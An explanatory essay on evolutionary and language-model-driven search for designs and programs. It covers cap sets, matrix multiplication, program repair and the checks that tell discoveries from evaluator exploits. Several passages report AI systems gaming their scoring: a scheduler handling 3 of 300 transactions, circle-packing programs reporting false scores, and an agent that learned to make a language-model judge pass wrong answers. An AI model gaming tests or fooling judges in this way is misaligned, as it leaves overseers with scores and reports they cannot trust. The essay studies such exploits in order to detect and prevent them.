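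A human-competitive result does not have to be new. Koza's group counted as human-competitive some circuits that genetic programming had reinvented, including a filter that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917. Reinventing the filter is impressive if nobody built the answer into the search, but an electrical engineer would recognise it.

#### Non-obviousness in patent law

To be patentable in the United States, an invention must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field who knew all the work that existed when the applicant filed. This is close to a definition of surprise for a specified, though imaginary, observer. How an inventor arrived at a design cannot count against it, so a design from an evolutionary search faces the same test as one from a flash of insight.

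Applicants can support their case with "unexpected results". They have to compare the invention with the closest earlier design and show that the difference is large enough to matter in practice and holds over the whole range that the patent would cover. Suppose the closest earlier antenna has an efficiency of 38% and the new one 93%. That is good evidence if specialists would have expected about 40% from the new one, but poor evidence if similar bent wires were already known to reach 90%. The range requirement would be a serious problem for Thompson's circuit, because a claim to the configuration on every chip of that model would cover many chips on which it works less well.

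In 2005 Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter received a US patent for controllers that they had designed with genetic programming. A controller keeps a machine at a target, as a cruise control does with a car's speed. The usual kind, called PID, adds up three terms:

correction = Kₚ × (current error) + Kᵢ × (accumulated error) + K_d × (rate of change of the error)

Engineers have to choose the three constants of a PID controller, and published rules exist for doing so. Genetic programming produced better rules, as well as controllers with a different structure from PID. The patent names three people as inventors because US law does not allow a machine to be one.

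Neither standard shows whether anyone was surprised. A team can confidently predict a patentable improvement and then achieve it. A patent examiner judges obviousness after reading the solution, so hindsight can make a good invention look obvious. The US Supreme Court warned courts about this bias in 2007. Both standards also favour useful results. The unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit were probably the most surprising thing about it, but they would earn it little credit under either standard.

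Outsiders can also judge a design without knowing how it was made. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved images that one team submitted to a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The evolved piece was among the 35.5% of submissions that the jury accepted and the 21.3% that won awards. Visitors did not know that it had evolved. This is decent evidence that the piece was good by the exhibition's standard, but one piece is little evidence about the method.

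### FunSearch and the cap sets

Mathematical records provide a clearer comparison, because anyone can look up the best earlier result and check the new one. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve that Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, used a language model to evolve short programs. Its best-known result concerns cap sets.

The card game SET is an everyday example of the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without forming a set. Mathematicians call a collection of these cards with no set a cap set in four dimensions, one for each feature, and ask how large a cap set can be in higher dimensions. They know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

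In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512. It evolved only a small function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a forbidden trio. One can easily check that the 512 points contain no such trio, but no one has proved that 512 is the maximum.

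The FunSearch team also raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with each added dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The known upper bound is about 2.756, so this closed very little of the gap. People contributed to the result by reading one of the evolved programs, noticing a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and restricting the next search to symmetric solutions. A bare list of points would have been much harder to learn from.

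Alhussein Fawzi, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that at the start of the project they did not know whether the method would work, so its success didn't contradict a firm belief. The new cap set was clearly novel but only moderately surprising.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

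The number 48 was not new. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four terms, so it needs two of the bracketed multiplications, which makes 32 in all. Products such as x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and can be reused, so they add just 8 multiplications, two for each of the four rows. The columns of the second matrix add another 8, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

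Winograd's identity requires that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂. That holds for numbers but not generally for matrices, so his method can't be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need this condition, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's can. The work for an n × n matrix then grows as n to the power log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792, compared with log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's. Other methods have even lower exponents in theory, but they are impractical.

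An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. So the claim that AlphaEvolve broke a 56-year-old record is correct only if its conditions are stated. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, who had the advantage of knowing that 48 was possible, published a method with 48 multiplications that is more widely usable because it needs no complex numbers.

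The AlphaEvolve team tried 54 matrix sizes. The system beat the best known result in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in 2. The team presumably expected to improve some of them, even if they couldn't say which. The 4 × 4 case stands out mainly because so many people had worked on it for so long.

### How much comes from evolution

Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so a good program from one might derive from its training data. Dharna and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether AI systems can create new knowledge or only fill in gaps between their training examples. They argue that their anecdotes support the first view, at least for systems that learn from rewards. One such system, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it discovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries,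 then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

AlphaGo Zero can't have copied its play from human games, because it learned from none. The source of FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's results is less clear. Their record-breaking results can't have been copied whole from the published literature, since nobody had published anything as good. But their language models may have supplied most of the ideas, and evolution may have done little more than try many variations.

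Memorization is harder to rule out for later systems. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method has been public since May 2025, so a language model trained after that may have had it in its training data. If a new system produces the same method, it could be reproducing it from memory. The safest evidence of discovery is a result better than anything published before the model's training data ended.

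#### Equal tokens instead of equal attempts

One way to isolate evolution's contribution is to compare it with independent sampling, where the same model writes each program from scratch. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs, which Oved and colleagues criticised as unfair in their October 2026 comparison at equal token budgets. In their runs with GPT-5 mini, the three evolutionary systems used between about 23,000 and 34,000 tokens per program on average, while sampling used only 4,000 to 6,000. With a budget of 27 million tokens, evolution at 27,000 tokens per program gets 1,000 attempts, while sampling at 5,000 gets 5,400.

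They used five tasks. Two were geometry problems, packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn triangle problem. The others were scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), sending data cheaply between cloud providers (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions. For each task they sampled 8,000 independent programs and ran each evolutionary system 40 times, with 200 rounds per run.

The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling at the same token budget, so 1.00 means a tie. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems. Oved and colleagues repeated the two geometrical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other three with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

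| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Haiku) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Haiku) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini) |

Oved and colleagues accept that the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task. With GPT-5 mini, evolution appeared to help only on the Heilbronn problem. On Cloudcast, it went from roughly a tie under GPT-5 mini to an advantage of more than 50% under Gemini.

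Checking for exploits changed the results more than counting tokens did. Before the check, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Counting only programs that scheduled all 300 lowered the ratio to 1.02. Counting tokens instead of programs lowered the average ratio across all 15 pairings only from 1.09 to 1.07.

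#### What the comparison means for discoveries

Even if evolution gets only slightly further than sampling, that could be the difference between matching a mathematical record and breaking it. Going from 496 points to 512 in the cap set problem is an improvement of 3.2%, and going from 49 multiplications to 48 in matrix multiplication is one of 2%. A margin of that size may be negligible for a company that wants a decent scheduler. Oved and colleagues did not test these two problems, so it remains unknown whether sampling with the same number of tokens would have found either result.

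The comparison also can't distinguish a model that has memorized an answer from one that is good at working it out. Solutions to the problem of packing circles into a square have been published, and a model that has memorized one will do well without evolution. Researchers could test for this by using new problems, or old ones with altered details, such as an unusual shape in place of the square. If sampling then does worse while evolution still does well, the earlier sampling results probably depended largely on memorized solutions.

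People also contribute to these results. Bäuerle and colleagues report that specialists spent many months learning to state problems in a form that AlphaEvolve could make progress on, and that a mathematically sound statement often did not suit it. The team built these lessons into an assistant that helps new users set up experiments. The 11 outside mathematicians in the study repeatedly revised their questions in response to early results, and they found new solutions in their own fields and published several papers. To work out what evolution added to one of those solutions, someone would have to rerun the search with the final question, the same model and the same number of tokens, but without the evolving population.

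## Checking a surprising result before trusting it

A surprising result shows that somebody believed something false, but not which belief was wrong. The result may be a discovery if the false belief was about the problem, but it is probably an exploit if the belief was about the evaluator. Feldt's nearly perfect brake controllers could have meant that stopping an aircraft was easier than he had thought, and he had to examine the simulator to find out that it wasn't.

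### How likely a fault is

Suppose that before a run, a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the evaluator has a serious fault. If it does, the search has a 50% chance of exploiting the fault and getting a perfect score. If the evaluator is sound, a perfect score requires a real breakthrough, which has a 0.1% chance.

In 100,000 such runs, 1,000 would have a faulty evaluator, and 500 of those would end in a perfect score. The other 99,000 would have a sound one, and 99 of those would end in a perfect score. So 500 of the 599 perfect scores would be false:

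P(fault given a perfect score) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

The researcher was initially 99% sure that the evaluator worked, but should now think it is probably broken. The probability that it is broken would be much lower if real breakthroughs were more likely.

| Chance of a perfect score with a sound evaluator | Probability of a fault after a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% |
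| 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% |

In the last row, a perfect score is equally likely whether or not the evaluator has a fault, so the probability of a fault stays at 1%.

The assumed 50% chance of finding the fault is high because an evolutionary search looks for high scores wherever they are. If a human engineer submitted one design to the same evaluator, with only a 1% chance of stumbling on the fault, the probability that a perfect score came from the fault would be about 9%. This difference is a good reason to check an evolved design more thoroughly than a conventional one with the same score. The 1% prior also looks too low for a new evaluator, given how often AlphaEvolve's users ran into exploits. With a 10% prior, the probability that the evolved design's perfect score came from a fault rises from 83% to 98%.

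A check can lower the probability of a fault again. Suppose a check catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound results. If the perfect score passes, the probability of a fault drops from 83% to about 35%. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality lowers it to about 5%. A second check that misses the same faults as the first adds little.

Surprise is a poor guide to which results need checking, though. A fault that makes every score 3% too high won't surprise anyone, so a team that checks only surprising results will miss it and publish the inflated scores. It makes sense to check some ordinary results too.

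### An impossibly small program that worked

Even if 83% of perfect scores are false, about one in six is real. Babak Hodjat found a real one while testing EC-Star, a platform that spreads evolution over many computers. His test problem was a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its input lines as an address and outputs the signal from the data line at that address. Lehman and colleagues report that the system evolved solutions with seemingly too few rules to solve the problem.

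Hodjat's team suspected an exploit. They ran the small solution on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation, but the solution was right every time. They were confused until they read the code and saw that the rules took advantage of the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

Rule order can save space. As a simple example, take a multiplexer with two data lines, A and B. The rules could be "if the address is 0, output A" and "if the address is 1, output B". If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, the second rule can be just "output B", because the engine reaches it only when the address isn't 0. In a larger problem, one broad rule can cover every case that a few earlier exceptions don't.

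The team was wrong about the minimum number of rules because it didn't account for the engine. The solution is correct on that engine, but it could fail on one that evaluates rules in a different order, so anyone moving it would have to keep the same order.

Hodjat's team chose a good test, because the solution would have failed it if their suspicion had been right. Rejecting the solution for its size would have been quicker but wrong. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where experts first dismissed an algorithm's proposed experiments as impossible, but later work validated them.

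### Watching the candidate and reading its code

The easiest check is to look at what evolved. Krcah found the problem with his second jumping score by watching the creatures, and manual inspection of GenProg's "perfect" programs showed that they were still broken. Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's users seldom read the winning programs, which could run to over 1,000 lines. The users relied mainly on pictures of what a program had constructed and on the shape of the score curve. Some let a run continue to see whether a simpler solution would turn up.

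Watching a solution run works when the observer would recognise the intended behaviour. It works badly when the same faulty simulator produces both the display and the score. An animation of Feldt's aircraft, for example, would presumably have shown a smooth stop. Watching also works badly for a circuit or a compression program, where there is little to see. Even when the behaviour looks right, the observer has checked only the cases they watched.

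An expert may notice errors that an algorithm's users miss. Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The models scored very high, which delighted the experimenters. Then a specialist saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

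### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one that played no part in selection. If a candidate passes all n held-out tests chosen at random, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so passing all 300 of 300 tests suggests a failure rate under 1%. This holds only for cases like the tested ones, and only if the team hasn't already used the tests to choose between candidates, because if 1,000 bad candidates each have a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass.

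Held-out tests can also share a flaw with the original tests. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its last response. Even a thousand new tests in the same order would not have revealed this flaw, which the researchers fixed by randomising the order.

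More varied tests also help during evolution. Cheng and colleagues evolved programs that schedule work on cheap cloud servers, which are available only some of the time. Programs evolved on a single availability pattern did worse on new patterns, and evolving them on a wider range of patterns reduced this problem.

#### The GenProg patches

Program repair provides clear evidence of how misleading passing tests can be. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard, 2015) re-examined the patches. It called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test in the suite, and correct if it fixed the bug.

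| GenProg, 105 bugs | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Reported as fixed | 55 |
| At least one plausible patch | 18 |
| At least one correct patch | 2 |

The two drops have different causes. The first happened because errors in the testing scripts let most of the reported patches pass tests they should have failed. Some scripts checked that the program exited without an error code but didn't check its output. The fall from 18 to 2 is more worrying, because the 16 rejected patches passed properly run tests and were still wrong. Most of them amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality, and a few introduced security holes.

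Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg. A deliberately crude method like this is a useful control for any evolutionary system, because if it gets the same score, the score isn't measuring the skill the designer had in mind. The repair record is also much worse than the GenProg anecdotes suggest, since in those a better test always led eventually to a proper repair.

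Later research found the same gap between passing the tests and being correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) gave GenProg one set of tests for small student programs and held back a second set. Patches that passed all of the first set passed about 69% of the second on average. Martinez and colleagues (2017) ran three repair systems on 224 Java bugs. The systems found patches that passed the tests for 47 bugs, and manual analysis confirmed correct repairs for 9.

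Long and Rinard offered an explanation in 2016. In the sets of patches that such systems search, wrong patches that pass all the tests are typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones. The earlier probability calculation applies here too. If one correct patch and 500 wrong ones pass the tests, and the search is equally likely to find any of them first, the first passing patch it finds will be wrong 99.8% of the time.

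Repair systems based on language models do much better, but some of their wrong patches are still counted as correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three such systems for real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own full test suite. They estimated that this and other weaknesses inflated the reported success rates by about six percentage points. These systems aren't evolutionary, so the figure can't be applied directly to AlphaEvolve and similar systems, which try far more candidates against the same tests.

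### Testing every case and proving the result

Hodjat could rule out a false score because every possible input to a multiplexer can be tested. With three address lines and eight data lines, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases, which a computer can test almost instantly. With five address lines and 32 data lines, there are 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, which is still possible with some effort. The equality function in Avida compares two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

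A proof can cover cases that nobody has time to run. To check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, a mathematician can write the entries as letters, multiply out the 48 products, and confirm that they combine into the 16 correct entries. If they do, the method works for every matrix it is meant to cover. This check doesn't depend on how the method was found or on trusting the system that found it.

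Both checks depend on the statement being checked. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns its numbers in order. GenProg's empty list satisfies that theorem, and a proof assistant won't detect that the theorem should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof about a robot is also limited by its assumptions about friction, motors and sensors.

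### From the simulator to the machine

Repeating a result in a second simulator can reveal a fault in the first if the two were built differently. If both advanced time with Euler's method, Sims's twitching swimmers would have gained free energy in both. Testing on real hardware avoids shared simulator faults, but each trial is slow, and a successful trial shows only that the result holds for that machine under those conditions.

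Many controllers that work in simulation fail on a real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. One way to narrow this gap is to add random noise to the simulator. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved neural networks to steer a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, around obstacles and toward a light. They used simulators with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. The real robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulator had the measured amount of noise.

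Adding noise lowers the average score of fragile exploits. Suppose an exploit scores 100 points, but only when a sensor reading falls in a band 0.01 wide. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to the reading, it lands in the band at most 8% of the time. The exploit then averages at most about 8 points, so a controller that reliably scores 50 without it will do better. With too much noise, however, a controller can come to depend on random jolts that don't occur in the real world.

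In 1997 Jakobi took the idea further with what he called minimal simulations. The designer models only the few features that the behaviour should depend on and varies everything else at random from trial to trial, so that no controller can rely on it. Training with randomised simulators has since become common in robotics, where it is called domain randomisation. Noise protects only against errors in the things somebody chose to vary, so it wouldn't have helped with a number that wraps round to zero.

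In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux suspected that the best controllers in simulation often exploit the simulator's mistakes, so they made agreement between simulation and reality a second objective.

1. The algorithm evolves controllers in simulation and occasionally picks one to run on the real robot.
2. It measures how far the robot's real behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour.
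3. From the few controllers tested so far, it estimates this difference for all the others, on the assumption that similar behaviours transfer about equally well.
4. Selection favours controllers that combine a high simulated score with a small estimated difference.

They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases it found controllers that worked well and transferred well, using only about ten experiments on the physical robot, far fewer than evolving on the robot itself would take.

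The method steers away from any behaviour that the simulator gets wrong, including behaviour that would work better in reality than in simulation. It could therefore miss a strange but excellent gait. This drawback is acceptable if the aim is to get a working robot quickly.

### Safeguards in language-model-driven evolution

When a language model writes the candidates, the safeguards can come before the run, during each edit, in the evaluator, or after the score.

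AlphaEvolve's AI reviewer, which its developers call a critique agent, does its review before the run. Users can also test the initial program and the evaluation function briefly on their own machines. Both checks are useful because a full run can take days. But Bäuerle and colleagues didn't count how many exploits the agent caught or missed, and they acknowledge that evidence that such tools work is limited. In practice, users launched a short exploratory experiment, watched what it did, fixed the loophole and started again.

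#### Restricting edits

Limiting edits to a marked part of the program, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, works only if the software enforces the limit. Poudel and colleagues traced the failure in their long run to version 0.5.1 of OpenEvolve, a system that Cheng's team also used. Its standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied edits didn't check them. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a legitimate one that scored 90.7, close to the team's best design. The later exploit, whose score was false, replaced it, and the search discarded the better idea. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would enforce the limit.

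#### Constraints on the output

Poudel's team also made the evaluator check each candidate's output before scoring it. A policy that discards tokens one by one must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. Enforcing this rule lowered the two false scores of 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0. The rule has to fit the design, though. Policies that keep whole blocks of text can't return an exact number of positions, so they needed a looser one.

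Researchers disagree slightly about how to treat candidates that break a constraint. Poudel's team treats them as invalid so that they can't enter the archive with a high score. Cheng and colleagues would give broken programs a reduced score instead of zero, because they sometimes contain good ideas. In one of their tasks, repairing a program that had timed out produced the best result of the run. The two aims seem compatible if programs that break a constraint rank below every valid one but stay available for repair.

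#### A second agent that looks for exploits

The most elaborate safeguard is a review of each candidate's code after it has been scored. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system in which a second language-model agent does this review. If the agent flags a program as exploiting the evaluator, that program can't become a parent.

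Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates, or 16.6% when the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. When the weaker model wrote them, the inspector flagged none. The researchers conclude that more capable models cheat more.

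This rests on two models, one task and two runs per condition, and nobody measured how often the inspector, which was the weaker model, was wrong. The runs without inspection give some independent support. In those, the stronger model's runs reported scores above ten billion, while the weaker model's best scores stayed close to the known record. Poudel and colleagues expect the opposite, that stronger reasoning models would be more likely to respect a boundary the software doesn't enforce, but they didn't test it.

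Inspection had a less impressive effect on the final result. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the stronger model's performance, but their own table doesn't support this claim.

| Model writing the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Best score with inspection | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
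| Weaker | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Inspection kept the leaderboard accurate during the run, but it never led to a higher best score. It also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

For the runs without inspection, the team threw out every score above 3. Geometry gives a slightly tighter limit. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1, and the sum of 26 radii is then at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. A false score of 2.7 would pass both limits and would have beaten the record. A separate program could catch it by checking all 325 pairs of circles for overlap and each circle against the four sides. Where an exact check like this exists, it is better than an agent's opinion.

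Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that no existing framework had a mechanism to detect such exploits is also too strong. Cheng and colleagues had already described ShinkaEvolve's correctness gate, which excludes invalid programs from evolution. Lange and colleagues (2025) had used language models to check evolved programs for graphics processors and filter out faulty ones. Outside evolutionary search, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, had combined held-out tests, language-model judges, detection of edited test files and human review. But a correctness gate can miss an exploit that passes its fixed tests, and Vesper may well be the first evolutionary framework in which an agent reads every scored candidate specifically to look for cheating.

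A language-model inspector can also be fooled. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned during training to produce output that made a language-model judge pass wrong answers. *Gaia2* also tested the judge directly, by giving it correct sequences of actions along with altered versions known to be right or wrong. Vesper's inspector would be easier to trust after a similar test.

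### Stricter testing for evolved products

Ronald and Sipper want evolved products tested more severely than conventional ones, because engineers have no theory of where an evolved product stops being safe. They suggest using the emergence test to trigger a review. If the designers can't easily see how the design produces the behaviour, the company should rigorously examine its testing process before releasing the product.

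They distinguish two kinds of problem. In the first, the design process is unpredictable but each product is easy to judge. An evolutionary algorithm for loading pallets may take a minute or an hour, but anyone can see whether the boxes fit. In the second, the product itself may misbehave later. A program that shares work among web servers may run well for months and then collapse when every server is full. Only the second kind puts customers at risk, and heavy testing finds the collapse before release, so the engineers deal with it instead.

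The argument is sound for evolved controllers, but it is better to decide whether to review a product by how well people can check it than by how it was designed. Conventional products also fail outside the range their designers considered, and some evolved products, such as a packing or a cap set, need hardly any testing because a short program can check them completely. For most evolved controllers, both criteria lead to the same decision.

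### Whether a verified design also has to be understood

People disagree about whether a result that passes a strong enough check still needs an explanation. The dispute is liveliest in mathematics, where a check can be conclusive. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the worry that AI systems will produce many correct results that nobody understands. Mathematicians can get an answer from a list of coordinates or a thousand-line program and still not know why it is true or what to try next.

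Mathematicians have had this argument before. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that no one could read in full. Georges Gonthier's formal proof, completed in 2005, removed nearly all doubt that the theorem is true but did little to explain why four colours are enough.

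Verification shows whether a result is correct and explanation shows why, so neither can replace the other. For a cap set of 512 points, a check is enough to settle the claim. An explanation is still valuable, as when the FunSearch researchers noticed a symmetry in a program and used it to improve the search. Bäuerle and colleagues think this approach can resolve the dispute, with mathematicians studying the candidates for patterns and forming new conjectures from them. That worked for some of the 11 participants, but it doesn't help when a solution has no pattern that a person can find.

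Machines are harder to check, because no test covers everything that will happen to them. Suppose an evolved controller for a water pump passes 3,000 varied trials on the real pump without a failure, and its designers can't say how it works. By the rule for held-out tests, its failure rate in such conditions is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the pump makes 1,000 adjustments a day and each trial tested one adjustment, the controller could still fail up to once a day on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

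The trials also don't show what happens under conditions they left out, and this is where an explanation helps most. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly at the temperatures where it evolved, and only someone who suspected that it relied on the chip's physics would have thought of warming it with a light bulb. The pump's designers have to guess which conditions to vary unless they know how their controller works. If they knew that it judged the flow by the hum of the motor, they would test it with a different motor.

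It would still be reasonable to use the pump controller within limits. The owner could run it only within the range of pressures tested in the trials, add a simple valve that opens if the pressure gets too high, and keep the old controller installed as a backup. The valve works whatever the evolved controller does, so the owner can rely on it without understanding the controller. An aircraft brake gives no chance to recover from a failure, so for that I would want an explanation of how the design works, or a design simple enough to explain.

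### Using exploits to find bugs and missing requirements

An exploit is a nuisance to someone who wants a walking robot, but it helps someone improving the simulator because it reveals a bug and shows how to trigger it. When developers of the video game NERO placed walls in front of evolving robots, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and let them walk up the walls. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by making a move enormously far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, a weakness that ordinary play would probably never have exposed.

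Engineers look for bugs on purpose, as Feldt suggested, by evolving test inputs and giving higher scores to those that come closer to causing a failure. Suppose a program crashes only when an input x equals 4,242. A random test over a million values has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the crash. If the fitness function rewards a small value of |x − 4,242|, an input of 4,000 scores higher than one of 9,000, and the search can approach 4,242 step by step. Testing tools can calculate such distances automatically from the conditions in a program's code.

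Mao, Harman and Jia (2016) built Sapienz, which evolves sequences of taps and other actions for Android apps. They ran it on 1,000 popular apps and found 558 unique crashes that nobody had reported. A crash is an unusually good target because it is a failure whatever the designer intended. Finding no failure is weaker evidence, because the search may not have tried the inputs that cause one.

Exploits can also reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that was twice as good as two earlier designs thought likely to be optimal. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which no optical engineer would have thought to forbid. Lehman and colleagues point out that such results lead experts to state knowledge they usually leave unstated, and Feldt's work led to proposals for using evolution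 to refine engineering requirements in the same way.

The team can then keep each exploit as a permanent test and confirm that every later version of the evaluator rejects it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this cycle for AI agents, using one model to search for exploits and another to repair the evaluator. It warns that a repair can make the evaluator reject legitimate solutions, so the team should keep some unusual but legitimate candidates too and check that they still pass. For example, a rule that only a robot's feet may touch the ground would have stopped Sims's towers from scoring by falling over, but would also have rejected the robot that walked on its elbows.
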